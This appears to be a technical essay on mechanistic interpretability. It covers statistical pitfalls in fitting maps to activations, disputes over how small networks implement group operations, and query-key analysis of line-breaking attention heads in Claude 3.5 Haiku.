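If n inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any n outputs. Seven activations in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so we could replace a head's seven outputs with random vectors and still find a matrix that maps the inputs to them exactly.

An orthogonal map is more restrictive. It fits exactly if and only if the dot product of every pair of inputs equals the dot product of the corresponding outputs. How restrictive this is depends on the shape the points form.

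Suppose the inputs form a regular heptagon in a plane, and the outputs are the same seven points in a different order. Of the 5,040 possible orders, an orthogonal map fits only the 14 shifts and reflections. Affine maps fit no others, because an affine map that sends the heptagon onto itself keeps neighbouring corners adjacent. A random order therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of fitting.

If the points for the seven days of the week are all equally far apart, which requires six dimensions, then every reordering preserves the distances. Each of the 5,040 reorderings therefore has an orthogonal map that fits it. A map that sends Monday to Thursday, Tuesday to Sunday and the other days to the remaining five in any order fits as well as a one-day shift.

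Real weekday activations lie between these extremes, so the number of dimensions we keep matters a lot. If we fit an affine map from k input dimensions to seven random outputs, the average R² is k/6.

| Input dimensions kept | Average R² for random outputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1.00 |

Engels and colleagues kept five dimensions when they read the weekday angle. An affine map from five dimensions to the seven average outputs would need to score well above 0.83, the score expected by chance, to be evidence of a relationship between them.

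Collecting more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because a thousand prompts still contain only seven days. A map that works only as a lookup table for those days will also do well on new prompts about them.

For an attention head, even a good fit in the plane is weak evidence. With fixed attention, the head's output is W_O W_V x, so some linear map always fits, and a rotation usually will too. For example, a head with random weights might squeeze its input through 128 dimensions, a common size. Random matrices of this size roughly preserve angles and relative distances, so an evenly spaced ring of weekdays would come out as a nearly round ring in calendar order. The best rotation and rescaling would leave only about 0.4% of the squared variation unexplained (R² ≈ 0.996), even though the head has learned nothing about weekdays. Independently fixed labels distinguish a head that shifts the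 day from this random one.

### Checks that a bad map can fail

A fitted map can memorise the output for each day and still pass a test on new prompts, so the test has to leave out whole days. If the points for the seven days form a heptagon in a plane, a map fitted to Monday through Friday predicts Saturday and Sunday exactly. If the points are equally far apart in six dimensions, a map fitted to six days contains no information about the seventh, and the smallest affine map that fits the six predicts the average of those six outputs for the seventh.

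When we leave one day out to test the map, we have to compute the averages and choose which directions to keep using only the other six days. If we subtract the average over all seven days first, the missing day equals minus the sum of the other six, in both the inputs and the outputs. Any linear map that fits the six then predicts the seventh perfectly, even if we scrambled the outputs.

Shuffling whole days gives a good null, for example by pairing all the Monday inputs with the Thursday outputs. Shuffling individual prompts makes the null too easy to beat, because it also breaks up the clusters that let a map memorise the days. With seven days, we can refit the map for all 5,040 orders. On an evenly spaced ring, 14 of them tie for best, so the smallest possible p-value is 14/5,040, or about 0.003.

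We can also check whether the fitted maps obey group laws. Let Rⱼ be the map fitted to a head's outputs before and after we move the prompt's weekday forward by j days. Then RⱼRₖ should equal Rⱼ₊ₖ, and R₁ applied seven times should be the identity. Small errors in R₁ compound when it is applied repeatedly. If R₁ turns the ring by 49 degrees, seven steps end 17 degrees short of a full turn. If R₁ is an affine fit that shrinks the ring by 10%, less than half of the radius is left after seven steps.

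The first law is easier to satisfy than it looks. With seven equally distant points, 721 of the 5,040 reorderings return every day to its place after seven steps. These are the identity and the 720 orders that visit all seven days before returning to the start. Fitting R₂ from its own pairs is a harder test, because a scrambled R₂ would also have to match two steps of R₁.

If we fit maps from a component's inputs to its outputs, the composition law RⱼRₖ = Rⱼ₊ₖ needs a small change. Suppose a component completes "two days from Monday" and similar prompts, and Rⱼ maps the ring of starting days to the ring of answers for a duration of j days. If the answers lie in a different plane from the starting days, we can't apply Rⱼ directly to the output of Rₖ. The law becomes RⱼR₀⁻¹Rₖ = Rⱼ₊ₖ, where R₀⁻¹ maps the answer back to the ring of starting days. We can fit R₀ on prompts about seven days, since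 seven days from Monday is again Monday.

One can also leave entire shifts out of the fitting data. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained an image classifier together with a matrix φ that represents a 36-degree turn. They penalised the difference between φ⁷⁰ and the identity, so they didn't have to specify that ten such turns make a full circle. During training, the network saw handwritten digits turned by at most 72 degrees in either direction. Beyond that range, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell sharply, but accuracy with φ stayed nearly constant around the full circle. The network learned its activations and φ together, so this doesn't show that an existing network's activations would follow the same rule. Dinh and Deny also know of no theory that says how far such a matrix can be trusted outside its training range.

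### Why the fit must use the component's own output

If we use the residual stream after a component as y, we fit x + f(x) instead of f(x), and the best map will be close to the identity whenever f(x) is small.

A block's output is usually small compared with the residual stream it is added to. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports measurements for attention and MLP blocks in OPT, a family of language models. The cosine similarity between a block's input and its own output was close to 0, but the similarity between the input and the stream after the addition was close to 1, because the stream vector was much longer than the vector each block added.

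Suppose the residual stream x has length 10 and a component adds random noise of length 1 at right angles to it. The identity map then predicts the new stream with a squared error of 1, compared with the new stream's squared length of 101. A fitted map would therefore explain about 99% of the squared length, even though the component did nothing systematic.

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) shows how much the residual stream can raise the score of a linear fit between layers. Its linearity score takes the activations at two successive layers, scales each set to a total size of 1, and subtracts from 1 the squared error of the best linear map between them. The score was close to 1 for every language model tested. Subtracting the earlier stream from the later one, which leaves only what the layer added, lowered the score significantly. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same score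 to models that also process images, and it too includes a version without the residual part.

Even a genuine rotation between two layers may have nothing to do with the task. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) factors out such rotations. It fits the orthogonal matrix that best aligns one layer's activations with another's on part of the training data, applies it to validation data, and searches for the steps of a logical deduction in what the rotation fails to explain. This makes sense if rotations only change how the model represents the same facts. But if a layer rotated the weekday ring by one day, the alignment would remove the computation we were looking for.

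### What fitted maps have shown about image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fitted maps of this kind to image representations long before anyone found weekday circles. They looked for a map M that turns the features of an image into the features of the same image after it is flipped, rotated or resized. They pointed out that some such map exists whenever the features determine the image, since one can recover the image, transform it and compute its features again. So they required M to be simple, usually affine, and required the same M to work for every image.

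They began with histograms of oriented gradients, which describe an image by the directions of its edges. Even for a small patch, M had about a million coefficients to fit from 1,000 training images, and ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Allowing only five non-zero coefficients for each output number, which set 99.8% of the coefficients to zero, worked best. For a half turn, a perfect M exists because the turn only reorders the features. The sparse fit found it, but ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, did not. A poor fit can therefore mean that the method needed more data, even when the relationship is exactly linear. With the energy readout, by contrast, no amount of data would have produced an exact linear fit.

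Lenc and Vedaldi then tested AlexNet, an image classifier that misclassified 43% of ordinary test images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees raised the error to 75%. They fitted a map to undo the rotation in one layer's activations, and let the remaining layers classify the result. The error fell to 44% when they applied the map after the first convolutional layer, and to 53% when they applied it after the fifth.

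This experiment also showed that a map's distance from the true activations can be a poor measure of its quality. From the third layer onwards, maps fitted to reproduce the activations came closer to them than maps fitted to preserve the classifier's answers, but caused more classification errors. Even a small error in the activations can cause a classification error if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

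*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same idea to newer networks and uses a stricter fit. It fits a matrix M for a quarter turn by minimising the combined error of M, M², M³ and M⁴, which builds in the group law. Training starts with M equal to the identity, which is also the baseline.

| Network | R² of fitted M | R² of identity | Share of the identity's error that M removes |
|---|---|---|---|
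| Convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| MLP, drawn shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ZooBot, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The vision transformer's activations hardly changed when the image turned, so predicting no change already scored 0.950. Its score of 0.981 is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the convolutional network's 0.993. The last column, which is a fairer comparison, shows that M captured nearly everything about how the first two networks respond to a quarter turn, but less than half for the galaxy and blood-cell networks.

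In all these studies the researchers rotated the input images, so the fitted maps don't identify a component that performs a rotation. Maps fitted to activations from edited prompts have the same limitation.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Linear maps may miss a real relationship, which is a reason to allow more complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues studied the effect of doing so in distributed alignment search, which fits a reversible function φ, the alignment map, to one layer's activations. The researcher chooses which coordinates of φ's output should represent a variable in some proposed algorithm. To test the choice, the researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from a second prompt, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish running. The score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

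Their theorem that an unrestricted φ can match any algorithm to any network rests on five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- every answer can be produced from some activation at every layer;
- the algorithm's steps can be placed in the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

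Under these conditions φ can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer. φ then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only converts the final activation into an answer.

In practice, a φ of limited complexity was enough to get a high score, even on a network that couldn't solve the task. One experiment used a small MLP that receives two pairs of vectors and outputs true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. When φ was orthogonal, the scores for two candidate algorithms dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the intermediate results separate. The drop disappeared when φ was allowed to be non-linear. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an MLP with random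 weights.

The other main experiment tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could still match them to an algorithm for it. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map φ matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the random starting weights onwards. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

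The non-linear maps scored low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The equivalent test for weekdays is to leave whole days out of the training data, and this result is another reason to prefer that test to one on new prompts.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. If there is reason to think the network represents a variable linearly, it may be best to allow only linear maps. Otherwise, one has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do that. They also think success on unseen inputs should count for much more. Their results on Pythia inclined them towards linear maps, but they say they can't formally justify this intuition.

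Even a linear map can connect directions in the activations that the network itself does not connect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Parasite Features* for cases where one direction separates two groups of inputs and another controls the output. If the groups are tightly clustered enough, an invertible linear map can join the two directions, so that swapping the input feature changes the output. The same holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

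One experiment demonstrated the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a one carries over to the tens. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had not found a carry variable that behaves this way, but adding a two-by-two linear map after the rotation produced one that controlled the answer. Yet deleting the two dimensions involved only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average. Other parts of the network might have compensated, but the model apparently had little need for this variable.

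A plot of the two dimensions showed that sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular direction. For a variable that a model did use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. We can test a fitted weekday map the same way, by checking whether changing the day in the prompt moves the activation in the direction that changes the answer.

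## Small networks trained on group operations

Researchers can read a network's weights directly instead of fitting maps to its activations. This is easiest in small networks trained on a single group operation, because we know the correct answer for every possible input, can run the network on all of them, and can inspect every weight. Even so, researchers have twice published conflicting accounts of how such networks work.

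### Adding numbers by adding angles

You can add 5 and 4 modulo 7 by adding their angles on a circle where consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, starting with 0 at 0 degrees. Then 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2.

A network that stores sines and cosines instead of angles can use the angle-addition identities:

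cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 5 and 4, the first gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is about −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate with angle γ by

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ.

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. Once the network has the sine and cosine of the sum, a single matrix can compute all the scores, because each score is a weighted sum of those two values.

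In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it didn't answer the remaining pairs correctly until after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

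With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network widens this gap by using several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, each step turns 360k/113 degrees around the circle. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35.

The network's embedding matrix had substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. This matrix sets the angle for each answer, so the researchers could not choose output labels to suit their claim.

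Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' activity along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found 44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β. The two coefficients are nearly equal, as the identity requires. Across the ten directions, the sine or cosine of the sum explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

Finally, they used ablations, removing parts of the computation to see whether performance suffered. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss, a measure of error that is lowest when the network is confident and right. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability.

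The evidence that this network adds angles is therefore strong, but it is less clear which component adds them. An MLP layer can compute the products in the identities, and so can an attention head if one input number controls how strongly the head attends to the other. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together.

### Multiplying matrices

In many groups, unlike in modular addition, the order in which elements are combined matters. For example, if three people sit on chairs 1, 2 and 3, swapping the people on chairs 1 and 2 and then those on chairs 2 and 3 gives a different seating from making the same swaps in reverse order. The six possible rearrangements, called permutations, form a group named S3. Below, ab means doing b first, then a.

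In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrix for a number can be a rotation by its angle. For S3, we can put the chairs at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a two-by-two matrix. S3 also has a sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The triangle and sign representations are both irreducible, meaning we can't break them into smaller representations.

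Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. Let ρ(a) be the matrix for a. The network:

1. turns a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab);
3. scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c.

If c is the right answer, the product in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle matrices of S3, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. For rotations of a circle, the score is 2 cos(α + β − γ), so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

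*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this algorithm is provably correct, but whether trained networks use it is an empirical question. Chughtai and colleagues looked for it mainly in a network trained on S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The network had one hidden layer and separate embeddings for a and b. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests on the rest. Every permutation appears in training, so a network can pass the test only by learning how permutations combine.

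The scores, embeddings and hidden neurons all seemed to fit the algorithm. The traces from the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a four-by-four matrix. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that encoded ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55.

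Recovering ρ(ab) can't show that the network multiplied two matrices. The scores are weighted sums of the neurons' activity, so if they match the traces in step 3, some weighted sums of the neurons must give the entries of ρ(ab), however the network computed the scores.

### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on S5 and on S6, the 720 permutations of six objects. They concluded that each neuron checks a simple fact about the answer, and that the networks don't multiply matrices except in the trivial case of the sign.

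A subgroup is a group inside a group. In S3, the two permutations that leave the person on chair 1 in place form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. If we apply that permutation last, this subgroup has three cosets, one for each chair the person on chair 1 can move to. If we apply it first, there is one coset for each chair that the person who ends up on chair 1 can come from.

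Suppose a neuron has to check whether ab sends the person on chair 1 to chair 3. This happens if b sends that person to some chair and a sends the occupant of that same chair to chair 3. The neuron can therefore assign one number to b according to where it sends the occupant of chair 1, and another to a according to whose occupant it sends to chair 3. It then adds the two numbers:

| | b sends 1 to 1 (−2) | b sends 1 to 2 (0) | b sends 1 to 3 (+2) |
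|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 3 (+2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a sends 2 to 3 (0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| a sends 3 to 3 (−2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when ab sends chair 1 to chair 3. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so this neuron is inactive in three of the six other cases too. A second neuron with all signs reversed is active in those three. When either neuron is active, the output weights raise the scores of the permutations that don't send chair 1 to chair 3. On S5, there are 25 pairs of starting and final chairs, and the results for all of them together identify the permutation.

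Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, then compared every neuron with every subgroup. Most neurons gave almost exactly the same number to all permutations in a coset. To test the coset account, they then changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects. Reversing the signs of the numbers for a alone should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing the signs for both a and b should preserve it, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lets one neuron compute what otherwise takes two, and it reduced the loss from two millionths to less than a billionth.

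### Two accounts of the same evidence

Coset counting can produce the scores that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence of matrix multiplication. Suppose a network scores each candidate answer c by counting the positions that the permutations ab and c send to the same place. In S3, the right answer matches on all three positions, three wrong answers match on one, and two match on none. Subtracting 1 from these counts gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces of the matrices that represent S3 as the symmetries of a triangle. In S5, the trace for the standard representation is also the number of matches minus 1.

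| Observation | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate with the traces | Explained | Explained |
| Removing the proposed circuit ruins accuracy | Explained | Explained |
| Weights favour a few representations | Explained | Partly explained |
| Each neuron gives one number to a whole coset | Not explained | Explained |
| Loss falls with an absolute value in place of the ReLU | Not explained | Explained |

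Each neuron takes a single value across a whole coset. This observation best distinguishes the accounts, because the matrix account only requires a neuron's input to be some weighted sum of matrix entries, and most such sums vary within a coset.

But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that the coset account doesn't explain why the networks' neurons don't mix representations. The neuron in the example would work equally well with 3, 1 and −1 for a, and −3, −1 and 1 for b. These numbers are also constant on cosets, but they include an added constant, which belongs to a different representation from the triangle's.

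### Corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by finding structure missing from both. For each representation, the network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. For S3, these could be the three corners of the triangle. For the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Each neuron computes the position of one of these vectors along a fixed line after a permutation has moved the vector. If the line is parallel to one side of the triangle, the corners' positions along it are proportional to 1, 0 and −1, as are the numbers 2, 0 and −2 above. The neuron has the same value for all permutations that move the vector to the same place, so it is constant on cosets. Its value is also a weighted sum of entries from a single representation's matrix, with no added constant because the corners'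 positions sum to zero.

The matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account and the cosets in Stander and colleagues' are therefore both present. Neither account had explained how the neurons work together. The circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, one vector for each input, and all the neurons have to use the same line. If we follow a with another permutation g, each neuron takes the input that another one had, and the old score of c goes to gc. The same works if we apply another permutation before b. The whole circuit is therefore equivariant in each input separately, which a test of single neurons would not have shown.

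This account also explains a result from Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, and they found that networks learned the standard one much more often. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

### From an explanation to a proof

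To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a guarantee about accuracy. They used a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had developed on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, then:

1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly;
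2. calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in the idealised network;
3. calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer;
4. counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

If the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealised network's scores, and that lead can be at most 6 smaller in the real network, the real network must also be right. The share of input pairs that pass this test is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. A false explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but the bound still holds because the program compares the idealised network with the real weights.

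Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without explaining anything, so the proof also has to be faster than that. The explanation makes this possible because the idealised network is equivariant in both inputs, so its lead is the same for every pair and one run is enough to find it. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

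Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and all of them answered essentially every question correctly. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks but 0% for about half, and it averaged 50.4%. They could identify the problem in many of the failures. In some networks, the neurons of one circuit didn't all use the same line, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the 55 networks without these problems was 91.7%. A bound based on the coset account was 0% for every network.

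Such a bound is high only if the explanation is accurate enough to guarantee the right answer on almost every input. This makes it a stricter test than a correlation, which averages over inputs and can stay high even if an explanation fails on many of them. It is also stricter than an ablation, which shows that part of the network matters but not that it works as described. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and their results went in the same direction as the originals.

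A low bound is less informative. The coset account describes individual neurons correctly, but Wu and colleagues say they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. The method is also hard to extend to larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that small, unstructured errors compound from one step to the next and weaken the bound.

### Clock and Pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and therefore can't multiply the inputs. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles but seemed to add them differently.

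Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm based on the angle-addition identities the Clock. The other, which they called the Pizza, starts with the point halfway between the two numbers:

½(cos α + cos β) = cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2)

½(sin α + sin β) = cos((α − β)/2) sin((α + β)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. A ReLU layer can approximate this doubling without multiplying the two inputs, because it can easily compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

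The Pizza's scores are the Clock's multiplied by |cos((α − β)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza can't use a circle to add two numbers on opposite sides of it, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give this midpoint, although the answers are 8 and 10. A network can make up for this by using several circles.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail:

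| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in the two inputs (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Independence of the right answer's score from the distance between the inputs (1 = independent) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

A Pizza network should respond similarly to both inputs and produce scores that depend on the distance between them, so the first network looked like a Pizza and the second like a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, but it would explain about 80% even in a perfect Pizza network, because the two formulas differ only by the distance factor.

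Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. Instead of studying neurons one at a time, they grouped all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency and looked at the shape that the group's inputs formed over all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Each neuron's input is approximately

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ′),

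where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs form a flat disc, the same shape as the Pizza's midpoints. If they are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four dimensions here. A Clock would instead produce a circle, because its first step already yields the summed angle.

The researchers found discs with both kinds of attention. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the group the researchers examined. They also trained hundreds of networks and counted the holes in the shapes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around a hollow space. The first layer again mostly formed discs with both kinds of attention. Only a simpler network that received the two numbers side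 by side, without adding or attending to them first, formed a torus.

The shapes are good evidence against a pure Clock, but they don't prove that the algorithms are identical, because a network that subtracted its inputs could form the same disc. The two kinds of network also differed on Zhong and colleagues' measures, and the difference was clear in how they responded to small changes in the inputs. In networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons received a term that depended on the sum. They describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity, so these networks may be Pizzas with a small amount of Clock.

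### What remains uncertain when every weight is visible

Both sides of the dispute over modular addition agree that the network's coordinate map takes two angles to their sum, but they disagree about which component computes it. If the network is a Clock, the attention heads multiply the inputs and write the summed angle. If the MLP layer's inputs form a disc, the heads have mostly added two vectors, and the MLP layer produces the summed angle. A claim that a particular head adds two angles could therefore be wrong even if the network as a whole adds them perfectly.

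In both disputes, the earlier descriptions were often accurate but incomplete. The permutation networks' neurons do use a few representations and are constant on cosets. The errors came from inferring how the neurons work together, and the later studies made progress by examining whole groups of neurons. Even when the weights are visible, a researcher still has to work out which neurons to group and which rival formula to test.

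A correct explanation of one network does not automatically apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random starting weights, and the networks learned different numbers and combinations of representations. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues found had learned to add with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks added.

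A network may also learn to add before a circle appears in its embeddings. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tracked how well networks respected rules such as a + b = b + a during training. The networks began to answer unseen questions correctly once they mostly followed these rules, and their embeddings usually formed a clear circle only later. A researcher who looked for a circle too early could conclude that a network that already adds correctly has no such mechanism.

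Some operations don't form a group. Multiplying by 2 modulo 6 sends both 1 and 4 to 2, so it can't be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines a transformer trained on this kind of multiplication. The transformer appeared to split the inputs into classes, each with its own Fourier features and its own way of undoing a multiplication. This structure explained a substantial part, but not all, of the network's scores. Large language models also use Fourier features to do addition, but a researcher can't run every input through them or assume that they have learned only one task.

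## Query-key weights: heads that compare two counts at an offset

Researchers can also read some of a large language model's weights directly, which works well for an attention head that compares two measurable quantities. In the best-known example, several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare the length of the current line with the width of the text. Gurnee and colleagues describe these heads as rotating one curve to align it with another. The weights support the claim that the heads align the curves, but they don't determine which curve rotates.

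### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, without character counts.

The study, first published in October 2025, uses as its main example a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line has 42 characters and ends with "also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop. Only eight remain, so the model should break the line. In a second version of the passage, the next word is "tin", which fits. Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped ordinary prose at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

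To do this, the model needs the character count, the line width and their difference, which is the number of characters remaining. It represents the count at every token, on the six-dimensional curve described earlier. The bends in this curve are easy to miss because a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations trained to predict the count) had an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the counts lie along a straight line.

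The model represents line width on its own curve. This width is the number of characters since the previous newline, and the model represents it at each newline token. An attention head can compare the current character count with the line width by forming a query from the current token and a key from an earlier newline. Gurnee and colleagues call heads that do this boundary heads.

### Passing both curves through one head

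The weight test has four steps:

1. Train a probe for each character count from 1 to 150. Each probe has a weight vector, which is a direction in the residual stream.
2. Train another 150 probes for the line widths.
3. Multiply the count vectors by the head's query matrix W_Q and the width vectors by its key matrix W_K.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between every count and every width, both before and after step 3.

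| Where the vectors are compared | Width that best matches count i | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | i | about 0.25 |
| Boundary head | slightly more than i | about 1 |
| Random head in the same layer | almost no pattern | not reported |

In a grid of counts against widths, the boundary head's best matches form a diagonal slightly to one side of the main diagonal. Because of this offset, the head attends to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full. The same offset works for short and long lines.

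The offset diagonal is unlikely to be an artifact of how the head was chosen. Gurnee and colleagues found the head through an attribution graph, which traces the features that influenced one prediction. They did not search for a head with an offset diagonal.

The random head is a more useful control here than it would be for a fitted rotation, which can fit even a random head's output well. Comparing counts with widths uses both the query and key matrices, and if both are random, they map counts and widths to unrelated directions. In a head with 128 dimensions, the cosine between a query and a key then typically has a magnitude of about 0.09. A value near 1 along a whole diagonal requires query and key weights that are matched to each other. One random head is a small sample, and scoring every head in the layer would be a stronger control.

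One weakness of the test is that it uses probe vectors in place of the model's activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that probes and activations transform differently under a change of coordinates, so a probe's weights don't necessarily represent what the head reads. Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarities between probe vectors for different counts follow much the same pattern as those between the average activations, so the substitution probably did little harm. Multiplying the average activations themselves by W_Q and W_K would avoid the problem.

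### A toy head in two dimensions

Suppose a head's queries and keys lie on a circle on which each character takes up δ degrees. The head places count i at the angle (i + ε)δ and width k at the angle kδ, where ε is the offset. The score is the dot product of the query and the key:

cos((i + ε)δ) cos(kδ) + sin((i + ε)δ) sin(kδ) = cos((k − i − ε)δ)

The score is highest when k = i + ε. It depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, so 42 characters on a 50-character line get the same score as 92 on a 100-character line.

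With δ = 2.4, 150 characters fill the circle. If ε = 5 and the lines are 50 characters wide, the newline's score is 0.50 after 20 characters, 0.81 after 30 and 1 after 45. All the newlines in such a text have nearly the same key, so the head is not selecting one width from many. The newline competes with other tokens for attention and receives more as its score rises.

A head could not do this if the count and the width were each a single number. The score would then be their product, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the boundary.

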